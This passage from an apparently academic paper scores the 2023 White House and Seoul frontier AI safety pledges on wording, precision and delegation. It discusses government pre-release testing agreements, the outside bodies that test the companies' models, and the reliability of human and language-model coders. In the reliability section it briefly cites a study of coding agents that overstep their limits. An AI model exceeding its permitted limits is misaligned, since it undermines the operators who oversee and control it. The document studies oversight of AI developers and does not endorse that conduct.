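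The solution is to score both the document and its provisions, as with legal status and wording strength. Each document gets one score for general powers to hear complaints, verify conduct and rule on breaches. Both pledges score 0 here. Each provision gets a separate score for any authority it gives to a particular outsider. A treaty with a strong court might score 0 on most of its provisions, so readers need to look at the document score too.

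### Bodies that arrived later

Some outside bodies have tested the companies' models, but the scores are based on the texts as the companies adopted them, not on company conduct.

Abbott and colleagues handle the ozone agreements similarly. They place the 1985 convention and the 1987 protocol in separate rows, and treat the later non-compliance procedure as a development in the regime. A coder can likewise score a company's testing agreement with a government as a separate document.

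The first new body was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023, days after they signed the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is the sort that commitment 2 describes, but its members are the companies themselves, so counting it would leave the delegation score at 1.

The government institutes could make more difference. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

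The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

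### What the testing agreements allow

The US centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it entered agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators can test models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research, including in classified settings. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

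This is substantial access, but the announcement mentions no power to delay a release, require a fix or rule on whether a company has kept a pledge. It calls the improvements that follow from testing "voluntary". The centre's remit is also narrower than either pledge. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* focuses its evaluations on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they would not cover topics such as the discussion of fairness and bias that White House commitment 6 recommends.

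Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. Someone outside the company therefore has authority over how the model is classified, although participation is voluntary. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

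It is hard to tell how this works in practice. The administration finalized the details of its tests in August, but *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public.

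The government may also have more influence than the documents give it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases. If the two sources are right, the government has real power over the companies, but that power comes from its own position, not from anything the companies granted in 2023 or 2024.

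### Who can stop a test

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute so that it could first make sure American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

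The episode is consistent with the wording of the Seoul text. Britain is not the home government of any signatory, so under paragraph I its institute could count as an independent evaluator or as one of the "other bodies" that a company's own government deems appropriate. For a few weeks the US government apparently did not deem it appropriate. The institute had expertise and a record of testing these companies' models, but it had no authority to insist on testing them.

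The American centre's position is different because it belongs to the home government of most of the leading developers. Its independence from that government is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre still does some public work, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

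Bradley and Kelley treat the outside body's independence as one factor in how far a delegation goes. The four-point scale records only whether the body is outside the company, so an independent inspectorate and an office that takes instructions from politicians would get the same score.

### The scores if later practice counted

The next table shows what would happen to the provisions most affected if a coder counted these bodies and agreements.

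| Provision | As adopted | With later practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | Government evaluators test some companies' models before release |
| White House 2 | 1 | 1 | The Frontier Model Forum is still a forum |
| Seoul I | 0 | 1 or 2 | The same tests can inform a company's risk assessment |
| Seoul II | 0 | 0 | The announced testing agreements give evaluators no stated role in setting company thresholds |
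| Seoul VII | 0 | 1 or 2 | Some companies give the US centre access that the public does not have |
| Seoul VIII | 0 | 0 | A company still has only to explain who is involved |

The higher figure applies if an agreement entitles evaluators to test each new model, and the lower one if the company can withhold a model from them. The British experience suggests the lower figure. NIST's announcement does not establish which figure applies to the American agreements.

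Counting the US agreements would raise scores for only some signatories, and no provision would reach 3. All five developers with announced US agreements are among the twenty Seoul signatories, and four are among the sixteen White House signatories. Samsung and OpenAI agreed to the same paragraph I, but a coder who counted the agreements would have to score it differently for each company.

Counting practice would also make it harder to distinguish authority that a company grants from testing that outsiders do on their own initiative. The US centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. Z.ai had released the model's weights, so the centre could test it without an agreement. Outsiders can therefore examine a signatory's model quite closely even when the signatory has delegated nothing to them.

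## The scores for all sixteen provisions and where they diverge

Seven of the sixteen provisions score 3 for wording strength, 2 for precision and 0 for delegation. They include the White House promise to reward people who report flaws and the Seoul promise to set danger thresholds, which commit a company to very different actions. No earlier published work appears to score both pledges on these dimensions.

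The table gives each provision's scores and the wording they are based on. Legal status has no column because it is low for both documents. The second duty in Seoul paragraph IV, not to develop or deploy a model, has its own row but does not count as one of the sixteen provisions.

| Provision | Wording | Precision | Delegation | Reason in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 1: red-teaming | 3 | 1 | 0 | "Commit" to a regime that is "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed"; the company picks its own experts |
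| White House 2: information sharing | 3 | 2 | 1 | "Commit to establish or join" a forum; what counts as a "mechanism" is open |
| White House 3: model weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Will" treat weights as core intellectual property; the limit on access is clear, "appropriately secure" is not |
| White House 4: outside reporting | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Commit to" rewards or a wider bug bounty; the kinds of flaw a bounty must cover are open |
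| White House 5: marking AI content | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Agree to develop" marking systems; "robust" is undefined and there is no date |
| White House 6: public reports | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Commit to publish" reports; "overall more powerful" and the date are open |
| White House 7: societal risks | 1 | 0 | 0 | "Commit generally" to aims such as "advancing privacy" |
| White House 8: great challenges | 3 | 0 | 0 | "Agree to support" research; almost anything could count as support |
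| Seoul I: risk assessment | 3 | 1 | 0 | "Will" assess risks before deployment; no minimum for an assessment |
| Seoul II: thresholds | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Will" set out thresholds; "severe" is undefined |
| Seoul III: mitigations | 3 | 1 | 0 | "Will" articulate how to choose and apply mitigations; a thin account would do |
| Seoul IV: processes | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Will" set out "explicit" processes, with a condition for continuing |
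| *Seoul IV, second duty: not to develop or deploy* | 2 | 1 | 0 | "Commit not to", if the company finds that it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds |
| Seoul V: investment | 3 | 0 | 0 | "Will" continually invest; no amount or result |
| Seoul VI: accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 | "Will" adhere to I–V; "sufficient resources" is undefined |
| Seoul VII: transparency | 2 | 1 | 0 | "Will" be transparent, with an exception the company judges; no minimum |
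| Seoul VIII: outside involvement | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Will" explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all"; no date |

### Close calls on precision

White House commitment 1 falls between 1 and 2 for precision, and it gets a 1. It requires outside experts, so a company's records could show a breach if it red-teamed a major release using only its own staff, however thorough they were. That requirement is too clear for a 1. But a 2 allows only one or two undefined terms, and this duty has four: the regime must be "multi-faceted", "specialized" and "detailed", and it covers "major" releases. A coder who gave more weight to the requirement for outside experts could reasonably choose 2.

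Commitment 3, on model weights, also uses vague terms, but a coder can check more of it. It limits access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, and a log of who had access would settle most disputes about that. The insider threat programme must be "robust", but the White House text also requires it to be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so company records would at least allow a comparison. Only "appropriately secure environment" has nothing to measure it against. The provision scores 2, and the best argument for a 1 is that this term governs the defences against outside thieves, which may be the part that matters most.

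Commitment 4 falls just short of a 3. A company with no bounty, contest or prize of any kind would clearly breach it. But a company may or may not comply if it adds its chatbot to an existing bug bounty and pays only for ordinary software bugs, not for ways of getting the chatbot to give dangerous answers. The commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses that new rewards should uncover, but it is unclear whether the example also applies to existing programs.

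Commitments 7 and 8 score 0 because even a company that had done very little could plausibly claim to have kept them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, while noting that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even alongside conduct that worked against the goal, because the text gave no way to weigh the two. Commitment 8 is equally open, since its examples of great challenges include "combating cyber threats" and a company could therefore cite almost any security product it was already developing.

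In the Seoul text, paragraphs III and IV both ask for a written account, but III scores 1 and IV scores 2 because IV is more exact about what the account must contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that they tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. Such a framework can still satisfy paragraph III, which asks only how the company will identify and implement mitigations. Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Those phrases are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which calls for "explicit" processes under which a company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds, so a critic could point to the missing process.

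Paragraph VI scores 0 on delegation because, in the text that AGORA reproduces, the companies review their own internal accountability and governance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) mentions these reviews in a passage about reviews by outsiders, so they could be mistaken for outside review. Paragraph VI is also vague about what good governance involves. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors, yet none of those seven companies clearly broke the paragraph by leaving them out.

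### Firm verbs and uneven detail

Fourteen of the sixteen provisions score 3 for wording. The other two are White House commitment 7, which uses the phrase "commit generally", and Seoul paragraph VII, which makes an exception for sensitive information. Precision scores are much lower, with eight provisions at 2, five at 1 and three at 0. Only White House commitment 2 scores above 0 for delegation, because of its forum.

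By these scores, the companies firmly commit to act, but they leave at least part of what they will do undefined and give nobody else the authority to define it. A single dimension would not show this. A reader who looked only at the verbs would think the pledges were strong, and one who looked only for an enforcement body would miss how much the pledges differ in what a critic can check.

The two texts distribute their precision differently:

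| Precision score | White House provisions | Seoul provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | II, IV, VIII |
| 1 | 1 | I, III, VI, VII |
| 0 | 7, 8 | V |

The White House list consists almost entirely of fairly concrete actions and two statements of general purpose, while half of the Seoul paragraphs fall between these two extremes. The Seoul text is most precise where companies commit to writing down something specific, such as a threshold, a process or an account of who was involved, and looser where they commit to ongoing work, such as assessing, investing, adhering or being transparent. That fits its design, since the signatories were agreeing to write their own rules, but it also means that a critic can more easily prove that a document is missing than that the work behind it is poor.

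On average, the Seoul text is worded very slightly more firmly than the White House text (2.88 against 2.75) and is very slightly less precise (1.25 against 1.38). For delegation, Seoul averages 0 and the White House 0.13.

These averages are only a rough summary, because the scores are ranks. Horton and Tennant (2011), in *Patient Reported Outcomes*, criticize medical researchers for a similar practice, routinely averaging patients' answers to questionnaires. They argue that scales that record only an order do not support that arithmetic, and that the total of several such items may not preserve the order.

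The precision averages show how easily this can go wrong. A coder could relabel the scores 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 3 and 4 without changing any judgment. That would treat the step from "nobody could determine compliance" to "broad discretion" as three times the size of the next one, which is not absurd. The White House average would then be 2.88 and the Seoul average 3.00, so the Seoul text would become the more precise of the two.

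The ranking reverses because neither text scores higher at every level of precision. Seven Seoul provisions score at least 1, compared with six from the White House, but five White House provisions score at least 2, compared with three from Seoul. Which text is more precise therefore depends on whether having an untestable promise is worse than lacking a fairly clear one. The White House text is better for holding companies to particular acts because it contains more promises that a critic could use.

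Relabelling the levels cannot put the White House text ahead on wording, because the Seoul text does at least as well at every level. But the difference comes entirely from one provision in each text. A coder who read "commit generally" as a promise with exceptions would give commitment 7 a 2, which would make the two sets of wording scores identical.

### Provisions whose scores pull apart

Seoul paragraph V and White House commitment 8 have the widest gap between firmness of wording and precision. Under paragraph V, companies "will" continually invest in their ability to carry out paragraphs I to IV. The verb is as firm as any in either pledge, but the paragraph names no amount, share of spending or result. A company with one employee who reads research on risk assessment could say that it is investing. The paragraph's other promise, to "contribute to and take into account" emerging best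 practice, is just as firm and has the same problem. A requirement to publish what the company had spent, or which tests it could now run that it could not run a year earlier, would give critics something to check.

Paragraph VIII is much clearer, but a company can satisfy it by stating in one sentence that no outsider is involved. The paragraph still matters, because a company may prefer to find an outside reviewer rather than admit publicly that nobody checks its work. Anthropic and G42 have gone further in their own documents and committed to commission compliance reviews of their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Under paragraph VIII they would have to describe those reviews.

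White House commitment 2 has the highest scores in the table, with 3 for obligation, 2 for precision and 1 for delegation. Its heading alone would get 1, 0 and 0. The body scores higher partly because it promises joining a forum for shared standards instead of sharing information. That change made the promise checkable, because forum membership is easier to observe than information sharing. Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen companies with joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but did not assume that members shared information about risks there.

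### What a total score hides

Adding the three scores would give each provision a single number from 0 to 9. The White House promise on bug bounties would get 5. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds would get 3, as would the promise to support research on society's greatest challenges. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the Seoul promise "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy.

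The total scores depend partly on the weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that all weights, including equal ones, are essentially value judgments. Adding the scores also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. A pledge that lost points for having no monitor could regain them by using a firmer verb, even though a firmer verb doesn't help anyone check whether a company has kept its word.

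However, no choice of weights would rank the Seoul promise above the bug bounty. The bounty scores 3 for obligation, 2 for precision and 0 for delegation, while the Seoul promise scores 2, 1 and 0. Ranking the bounty higher is correct for legalization, because a critic could much more easily catch a company breaking that promise. The ranking is wrong only if a reader treats it as a ranking of importance, which also depends on stringency.

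Other ways of combining the scores have different faults. The next table compares these methods for six provisions and the promise not to develop or deploy. The last two columns rank these seven promises by one dimension first, using the others in turn only to break ties.

| Promise | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Rank, wording first | Rank, legal status first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2: forum | 3/2/1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
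| White House 4: bug bounties | 3/2/0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| White House 8: great challenges | 3/0/0 | 3 | 0 | 3= | 5= |
| Seoul V: investment | 3/0/0 | 3 | 0 | 3= | 5= |
| Seoul VII: transparency | 2/1/0 | 3 | 0 | 5= | 3= |
| Seoul IV: not to develop or deploy | 2/1/0 | 3 | 0 | 5= | 3= |
| White House 7: societal risks | 1/0/0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5= |

Taking the minimum gives each promise the lowest of its three scores, on the theory that a pledge is only as good as its weakest part. Firm wording then can't make up for the lack of a monitor. But fifteen of the sixteen provisions have no delegation, so they all get 0, and a promise to publish reports scores the same as a promise to advance privacy. Multiplying the scores has the same result. If a coder leaves out delegation and takes the lower of obligation and precision, this is always the precision score, because no provision scores higher on precision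 than on obligation.

Abbott and colleagues rank agreements by obligation first, delegation second and precision last. If a coder measures obligation by strength of wording, Seoul paragraph V's untestable promise to invest ranks above both the transparency promise and the promise not to develop or deploy. This poor result comes from misapplying their order. They give the most weight to legal obligation, which brings legal claims, procedures and remedies, and a firm verb in a voluntary pledge brings none of these.

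If the coder uses legal status, as their definition implies, all the provisions tie on obligation. Delegation then separates only the forum from the rest, and precision, the dimension they rank last, decides all the other places. Anyone who needs a single ranking of the provisions in these two pledges would do better to use precision alone than the total of all three scores.

A total score can still be useful when its authors publish the component scores. OECD guidance accepts composite scores, even though there is no objective way to choose the weights, as long as the process is transparent. Stelling and colleagues combine 65 weighted criteria into one percentage for each company's framework, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and calculate that a company adopting all of its peers' best practices would score 54%. They also report separate scores for four parts, which show a difference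 that the 54% total hides. The best available practice reaches 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so a company could copy good governance from its peers but would find much less to copy on risk analysis and evaluation.

### Where the pledges fall in the eight-row table

"The Concept of Legalization" has a table of eight combinations of obligation, precision and delegation. Both pledges have low obligation in this table because it rates obligation by legal status, and neither pledge is legally binding. Both also have low delegation, since a single forum across sixteen provisions is too little even for a moderate rating. That leaves row VII, where precision is high, and row VIII, where it is low.

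The Seoul text belongs in row VIII because only three of its eight provisions score 2 for precision. The White House text could go in row VII or row VIII. Five of its provisions score 2, and Abbott and colleagues put the Helsinki Final Act in row VII although they consider it only moderately precise. A coder who was equally lenient would put the White House text there too. A stricter coder would put it in row VIII because none of its provisions score 3 and two score 0. With a moderate level, both texts could be described as low on obligation, moderate on precision and low on delegation, which is more accurate than either row.

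Row VIII is also an odd category for a published list of promises. Besides the Group of 7, it contains spheres of influence and the balance of power, which Abbott and colleagues do not regard as legal institutions in any real sense. The obligations attached to spheres of influence during the Cold War were largely tacit, whereas the AI companies put theirs in writing, where critics can quote them. The row groups these arrangements together because its only criterion is a low score on each dimension.

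The rows are more useful for showing what a redraft could change. Defining terms such as "severe" and adding dates would move the Seoul text towards row VII. Appointing an outside monitor would move it to row VI. Doing both would move it to row IV. None of these changes would require a legally binding pledge. The Federation of American Scientists calls the June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models "a textbook example of soft law", but it gives the federal government a defined role in assessing models before release, which neither pledge gives to anyone.

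### Re-scoring three disputed provisions

Some of these results might depend on rules that another careful coder would reject. OECD guidance recommends recalculating a composite under other plausible choices to see what changes. Three of the scoring choices are especially open to dispute:

- **White House 2, scored by its heading.** The heading is the part that tells readers what the commitment is about, and the only part that companies outside the White House list took on. The scores fall from 3/2/1 to 1/0/0.
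- **Seoul II, scored as broad discretion.** A coder may think that a duty to set a threshold has little content when the company can set it anywhere. Precision falls from 2 to 1.
- **Seoul IV, scored by the promise not to develop or deploy.** Most readers probably regard this as the point of the paragraph. The scores fall from 3/2/0 to 2/1/0.

In each pair of figures below, the White House text comes first and the Seoul text second.

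| Version | Provisions with wording at 3 | Provisions with precision at 2 | Average precision | Provisions with any delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 7 and 7 | 5 and 3 | 1.38 and 1.25 | 1 and 0 |
| White House 2 by its heading | 6 and 7 | 4 and 3 | 1.13 and 1.25 | 0 and 0 |
| Seoul II as broad discretion | 7 and 7 | 5 and 2 | 1.38 and 1.13 | 1 and 0 |
| Seoul IV by its second duty | 7 and 6 | 5 and 2 | 1.38 and 1.13 | 1 and 0 |
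| All three changes | 6 and 6 | 4 and 1 | 1.13 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 |

In every version, at least twelve of the sixteen provisions keep a 3 for wording, none reaches 3 for precision, and at most one involves any delegation. The general pattern of firm verbs, incomplete definitions and little or no outside authority therefore does not depend on these three choices.

The comparison between the texts is less secure. The Seoul text has a slightly higher average for wording, but both texts average 2.75 if paragraph IV is scored by its second duty. Scoring White House commitment 2 by its heading would also raise the Seoul text's average for precision from below the White House text's to above it. The White House text still has more provisions at 2 for precision in every version, but each text would have three if a coder used that heading and also lowered commitment 3 to 1. A coder who scored all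 eight White House commitments by their headings would probably lower commitment 3, because its heading omits the limit on who can access the weights.

The delegation scores are the most sensitive to a single scoring rule. The White House text gets its only delegation point from the forum in commitment 2, so scoring that commitment by its heading would leave both pledges with no delegation points, even though the companies' actual arrangements would be the same.

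## Reliability of the scores and objections to the framework

Only one coder has scored the sixteen provisions. Rescoring the disputed ones shows how much the results change when that coder changes a judgment, but not how often a second coder would disagree. The nearest evidence on that comes from Wang and colleagues, who had two people score the same companies against the White House text.

### Agreement beyond chance

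Two of the paper's authors independently answered all 480 yes-or-no questions, 30 for each of sixteen companies, and gave a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a final score.

Raw percentages make yes-or-no scoring look better than it is, because two people flipping coins would agree about half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

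kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder gives each score. The final scores total 53.3% of the available points. If both coders gave points at that rate, they would both give a point by chance 28.4% of the time (0.533 × 0.533) and both withhold it 21.8% of the time (0.467 × 0.467). Chance agreement would then be 50.2%. With observed agreement of 75.6%, kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.51.

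The scorers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The assumed rate of giving points makes little difference. If one scorer had given points 60% of the time and the other 45%, kappa would be 0.52.

On a widely used scale, reprinted in *LAMUS* (2026), a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one of 0.61 or above is "substantial". *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies stricter cut-offs to a similar measure, treating anything below 0.67 as unreliable and only 0.80 or more as reliable. These labels are conventions, but 0.51 is only "moderate" on the first scale and would be unreliable on the second.

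Even a kappa of 0.51 may overstate how well the scorers agreed on the harder questions, because it pools them with easy ones. For example, all sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, and the scorers probably had little trouble agreeing on that.

Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording, including how it applied to each company, as a core source of disagreement, along with the uneven detail in companies' public documents. A coder who scores only the text avoids the second problem. But their two scorers chose between only two answers, and the team refined its criteria as disagreements came up. A coder scoring precision must choose among four levels and judge the ambiguity itself. Their kappa therefore suggests that this kind of wording can be hard to score consistently, but it doesn't estimate how well two coders would agree on precision.

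The scorers' disagreements could also help test the precision scores. If vague wording caused many of them, the scorers should have disagreed more often about White House commitments 7 and 8, which score 0 for precision, than about commitment 4, which scores 2. Sorting the 117 disagreements by commitment would show whether they did.

### When almost every score is zero

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most provisions, if they give nearly everything the same score, as they would for delegation. Suppose two coders each find delegation in only one of the sixteen provisions. The first gives a point to White House commitment 2 for its forum. The second doesn't count a forum of companies as delegation, but gives a point to commitment 1 for its outside experts. They agree on fourteen of the sixteen provisions, yet kappa is about -0.07, slightly worse than chance.

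| | Second coder gives 1 | Second coder gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First coder gives 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First coder gives 0 | 1 | 14 |

The two sets of scores agree on 14 of 16 provisions, or 87.5%. But each set has fifteen 0s out of sixteen scores, so the agreement expected by chance is (15/16)² + (1/16)², or 88.3%. Kappa is (0.875 − 0.883) / (1 − 0.883), or about −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

Both figures are correct. The coders agree that the pledges delegate almost nothing, but they disagree about which provision is the exception. Their agreement on the zeros does not raise kappa, because two coders who each assigned a single point at random would usually agree on the zeros too. If the second coder had found no delegation, the two would have agreed on 15 of 16 provisions and kappa would be 0. If neither had found any, they would have agreed on every provision and kappa would be undefined,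 because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Other researchers have had the same problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared an automated judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two others, which the paper largely attributes to how rare those violations were. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, two coders agreed on 91% of incidents for one question and 80% for another, but the kappas were nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.46. Most incidents fell into one category, and the article recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate.

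For delegation, it is best to report the whole table and name the disputed provisions. Agreement can then be given separately for each score. The two coders gave 30 zeros between them, 28 of which matched, and two ones, neither of which matched.

Using another coefficient would not solve the problem. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa because rare categories affect AC1 less. In one case, AC1 was 0.90 and kappa was 0.62. In the delegation example, AC1 would be about 0.86, a high value that would hide the coders' disagreement about the only delegation either of them found.

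### Scores that have an order

Plain kappa also counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. If one coder gives a provision 2 for precision, a 1 from the other coder counts the same as a 0. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. In its simplest form, it is 1 minus the ratio of the average gap between the coders' scores to the average gap expected by chance.

Suppose two hypothetical second coders each disagreed with three of the original precision scores. The first decides three close cases differently, raising the score for White House commitment 1 to 2 and lowering the scores for White House commitment 3 and Seoul paragraph II to 1. The second gives 0 to three provisions that originally scored 2.

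| Second coder | Raw agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs by one level on three provisions | 81% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Differs by two levels on three provisions | 81% | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Plain kappa is slightly higher for the coder whose disagreements are more serious, and weighted kappa corrects this. However, this version of weighted kappa treats every step on the scale as the same size, which is not justified because the scores are only ranks.

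Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice for precision. It compares coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows for more than two coders and missing scores. Its ordinal version measures the gap between two levels by how many scores fall between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps. But like kappa, it is sensitive to rare categories. Fourteen of the sixteen provisions score 3 for wording, so the wording scores need a full table as much as the delegation scores do.

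Sixteen provisions is also a very small sample. Changing one score moves raw agreement by about six percentage points, and a kappa of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1. The pledges contain no more provisions to score, so a better test of the scoring rules would need other texts.

### Language models as coders

Language models could apply the rules to many more pledges than people have time to read. Of the recent tests, *LAMUS* comes closest to this task. It used LLaMA-3-70B, an open model from 2024, to label sentences from American court decisions by their role in a legal argument. When people verified the labels, kappa was 0.85. That is encouraging, although checking a label is easier than choosing one if the checker can see the model's answer.

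In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), two doctoral researchers in law separately coded 30 Reddit posts about AI-generated legal advice and 89 reactions to them, using the same written rules for assigning categories. When they sorted the reactions into ten categories of stance, their kappa was 0.66. The model's kappa against the final expert labels was 0.74, but this doesn't prove that the model was better than either researcher, because those labels were settled after the researchers' disagreements had been resolved. The researchers agreed much less on a finer classification of risks, where their labels overlapped by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring pledges for precision may be closer to that task, since both depend on interpretation.

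Earlier results are consistent with this. *The Law of Stop* cites Jonathan Choi's 2024 finding that GPT-4 did about as well as human coders in legal research, and Petter Törnberg's 2025 finding that it was more accurate than human coders on political social media messages.

A model's agreement with people needs to be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) is designed to make this comparison. For each of several political science studies, its three authors, all doctoral students, coded a random sample of 100 texts, using the same codebooks as the models and without discussing difficult cases. If two careful people reach an alpha of only 0.5 on a task, a model that reaches 0.5 with each of them is doing as well as a person.

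Reliability may depend more on the codebook than on who applies it. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models coded 198 chat transcripts, none of which had been used for the codebook's examples, and their kappas with the author's labels ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The author attributes the improvement to the codebook rather than to the models' general competence. In the same study, alpha among three human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after someone ruled on their disagreements, but the author warns that the higher figure largely measures how consistent those rulings were. The same caution applies to the final scores of Wang and colleagues, who settled on a single answer to every question through discussion. Their agreement cannot show that another team would have reached the same answers.

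A current model could probably apply the scoring rules for the AI pledges consistently, but the sixteen provisions would be a poor test of this because the rules use phrases from them, such as "commit generally" and "as appropriate", as examples. A model given those examples would already have many of the answers. A fairer test would use pledges that were not used to write the rules, such as the Paris Call or the September 2026 Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

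At least two people should score those texts independently before any model does. Running one model ten times is not the same as having ten independent coders, and models from different companies may make the same misreadings because they were trained on much of the same text. Models would still be useful for finding weak rules. If some score a phrase 1 and others score it 2, the rule for that phrase probably needs rewriting.

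### Whether the dimensions are too narrow

Close agreement between coders would show that the coding rules are clear, but not that obligation, precision and delegation are the right things to measure. Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, argue that defining legalization by these three features is unnecessarily narrow. They argue that law also depends on custom, on whether people consider it legitimate, and on how people make and apply it. They suggest that "legal bureaucratization" would be a more accurate name for what Abbott and colleagues describe.

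Critics of the framework are especially doubtful about precision and delegation, because much effective international law has little of either. States settle maritime boundaries according to "equity", an imprecise standard. Outside Europe, human rights law influences governments even though they are not compelled to answer to any court. More precision can even reduce obligation if detailed, inflexible rules deter potential members.

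Finnemore and Toope mainly object that Abbott and colleagues define obligation by its effects, such as bringing legal procedures into play, and never explain what makes anyone feel bound. They argue that this feeling comes from legitimacy, and that people are more likely to feel bound by rules that are clear, public and fairly stable, that they helped to make, and whose purpose they understand.

The two critics take some of their evidence from a study in the journal issue they were answering. Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink compared three areas of human rights law in Latin America. Compliance was worst on torture, the most legalized of the three, and best on democratic governance, the least legalized. Lutz and Sikkink give more weight to a change in norms that spread across the region in the 1970s and 1980s than to legalization. Three areas in one region are too few to settle how legalization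 affects compliance, and governments may write their strictest rules for the abuses that are hardest to stop. The finding also doesn't contradict the definition of legalization, which doesn't cover compliance. But it is a good reason not to treat a high legalization score as a prediction of compliance.

In *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), Goldstein and colleagues, who edited that issue, complained that their critics had offered no alternative concept that was as broad as the critics wanted without sacrificing "conceptual and theoretical coherence". They added that they had considered their own approach dynamic and attentive to process.

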